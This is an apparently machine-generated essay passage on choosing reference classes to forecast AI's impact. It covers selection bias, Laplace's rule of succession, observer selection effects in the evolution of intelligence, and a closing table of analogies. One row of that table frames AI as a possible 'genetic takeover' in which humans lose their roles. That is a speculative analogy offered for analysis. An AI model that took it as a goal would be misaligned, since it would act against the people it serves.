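Hanson's list of growth modes includes only events that raised the growth rate. It leaves out writing and printing, which might have seemed just as promising to people at the time. The list can therefore help estimate how large the next acceleration might be, if there is one, but not how likely AI is to cause one.

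A technology usually gets called general-purpose only after it has spread widely, so lists of general-purpose technologies tend to leave out the ones that fell short of expectations. In the 1950s, many people expected nuclear power to become as important as electricity, but hardly anyone lists it with electricity now. Similarly, biologists know much more about the partnership that produced the complex cell than about partnerships between microbes that broke up and left no descendants.

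taw's class could be biased in the other direction. People remember failed prophecies as prophecies, but when someone correctly predicts a great change, others may remember it as good science or good business. A fairer list would use only features that people could have seen beforehand, and include every case that had them.

### What two or four cases can tell us

Even a fairly chosen class may be too small. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen again. If it has happened in $s$ out of $n$ similar cases, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

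$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, we considered every underlying rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Its estimate is the share of successes after adding one success and one failure to the observed cases. With no cases, it gives 50%. Two successes out of two raise this to 75%, and four out of four raise it to about 83%.

After $n$ successes in a row, the chance that the underlying rate is below one half is $(1/2)^{n+1}$. This chance is one in 32 after four cases but one in eight after two, so two cases can't even rule out that the event usually doesn't happen.

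The starting assumption also matters a lot when there are so few cases. Suppose someone starts with a chance of 10%, as if they had already seen one success and nine failures. After two successes, their estimate rises to only 3/12, or 25%, while Laplace's rule gives 75%. After 100 successes out of 100, the two estimates would be 92% and 99%, so the difference would hardly matter.

Laplace's rule assumes that every case is drawn from the same population, which favors the evolutionary comparisons. If AI differs from the earlier cases in some important way, they are even weaker evidence than these figures imply. A long list can also contain fewer independent cases than it seems to. If 1,000 prophecies had failed and none had succeeded, the rule would give the next one about a 0.1% chance of success. But if most of them came from different readings of the same few religious texts, they would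 be closer to a handful of independent cases than to 1,000.

### Observers only see the successes

Selection can also happen without anyone choosing the cases, because only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved. They will always find that it evolved among their own ancestors, whether it appears on one in ten planets with life or one in a trillion.

The time intelligence took to evolve can be just as misleading. Suppose intelligence depends on a single unlikely step, and planets stay habitable for five billion years. If the step takes 100 billion years on average, it happens in time on about 5% of planets, and if it takes 1,000 billion years, on about 0.5%. But on the planets where it happens in time, it takes about 2.5 billion years on average in both cases, because slower attempts don't finish before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Observers could tell almost nothing from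 their own planet's history about which number was right.

If there are several such steps, the average gaps between them are also about equal, even if some steps are much harder than others. Later gains in intelligence could therefore have been extremely lucky even though they didn't take natural selection longer and longer. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that the steady pace of those gains means intelligence must have been fairly easy to improve.

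Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012 and suggested looking at animals outside our own line of descent. Octopuses can solve puzzles, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, probably before either had more than a simple nervous system. Crows make tools, although the common ancestor of birds and mammals lived over 300 million years ago. Humans could exist without clever octopuses or crows, so these animals' abilities are better evidence than our own that some kinds of intelligence evolve fairly easily. They provide little evidence about language or science, which evolved only once as far as we know.

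Our existence still proves that human intelligence is physically possible. The selection effect matters when someone uses our history to estimate how hard it was for evolution to produce that intelligence, or how hard it would be for engineers.

A reader of taw's post noticed that the same problem affects predictions of human extinction. These predictions have all failed, but they would have failed in every world where people are still around to count them, so their record is a poor reason to feel safe.

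### The candidate classes

The homework experiments had many past cases that were about as similar to the new case as to each other. None of the classes people propose for AI comes close to this.

| Class | Number of cases | Shared cause | Prediction for AI | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world | Hundreds, many copied from one another | Hope or fear with little evidence | Nothing much happens | AI systems exist, and people can test them |
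| New kinds of search | 2: the first replicator and human intelligence | A new way to build on earlier successes | Change far beyond earlier trends | AI begins in an economy of people who build and own it |
| Accelerations in world growth | 2: farming and industry | Disputed | Output doubles within weeks or months | Both earlier changes still needed human labour |
| General-purpose technologies | About 24 | People reorganise their work around a new tool | Large effects over decades | AI can do some of the reorganising and inventing |
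| Major transitions | 7 on the 2015 list, fewer by the strict definition | Shared reproduction, in the strict cases | Humans lose the ability to reproduce alone | People have children without AI |
| Genetic takeovers | 1 well supported (RNA to DNA) and 1 conjectural (clay) | A new material carries heredity better | Humans lose some or all of their roles | AI runs outside human bodies, on computers that people build |
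| Technologies that overtake an adaptation | 32 candidates, few measured so far | Ideas improve faster than genes, and machines can use other fuels | AI overtakes some human abilities before others | AI can speed up the search for ideas |
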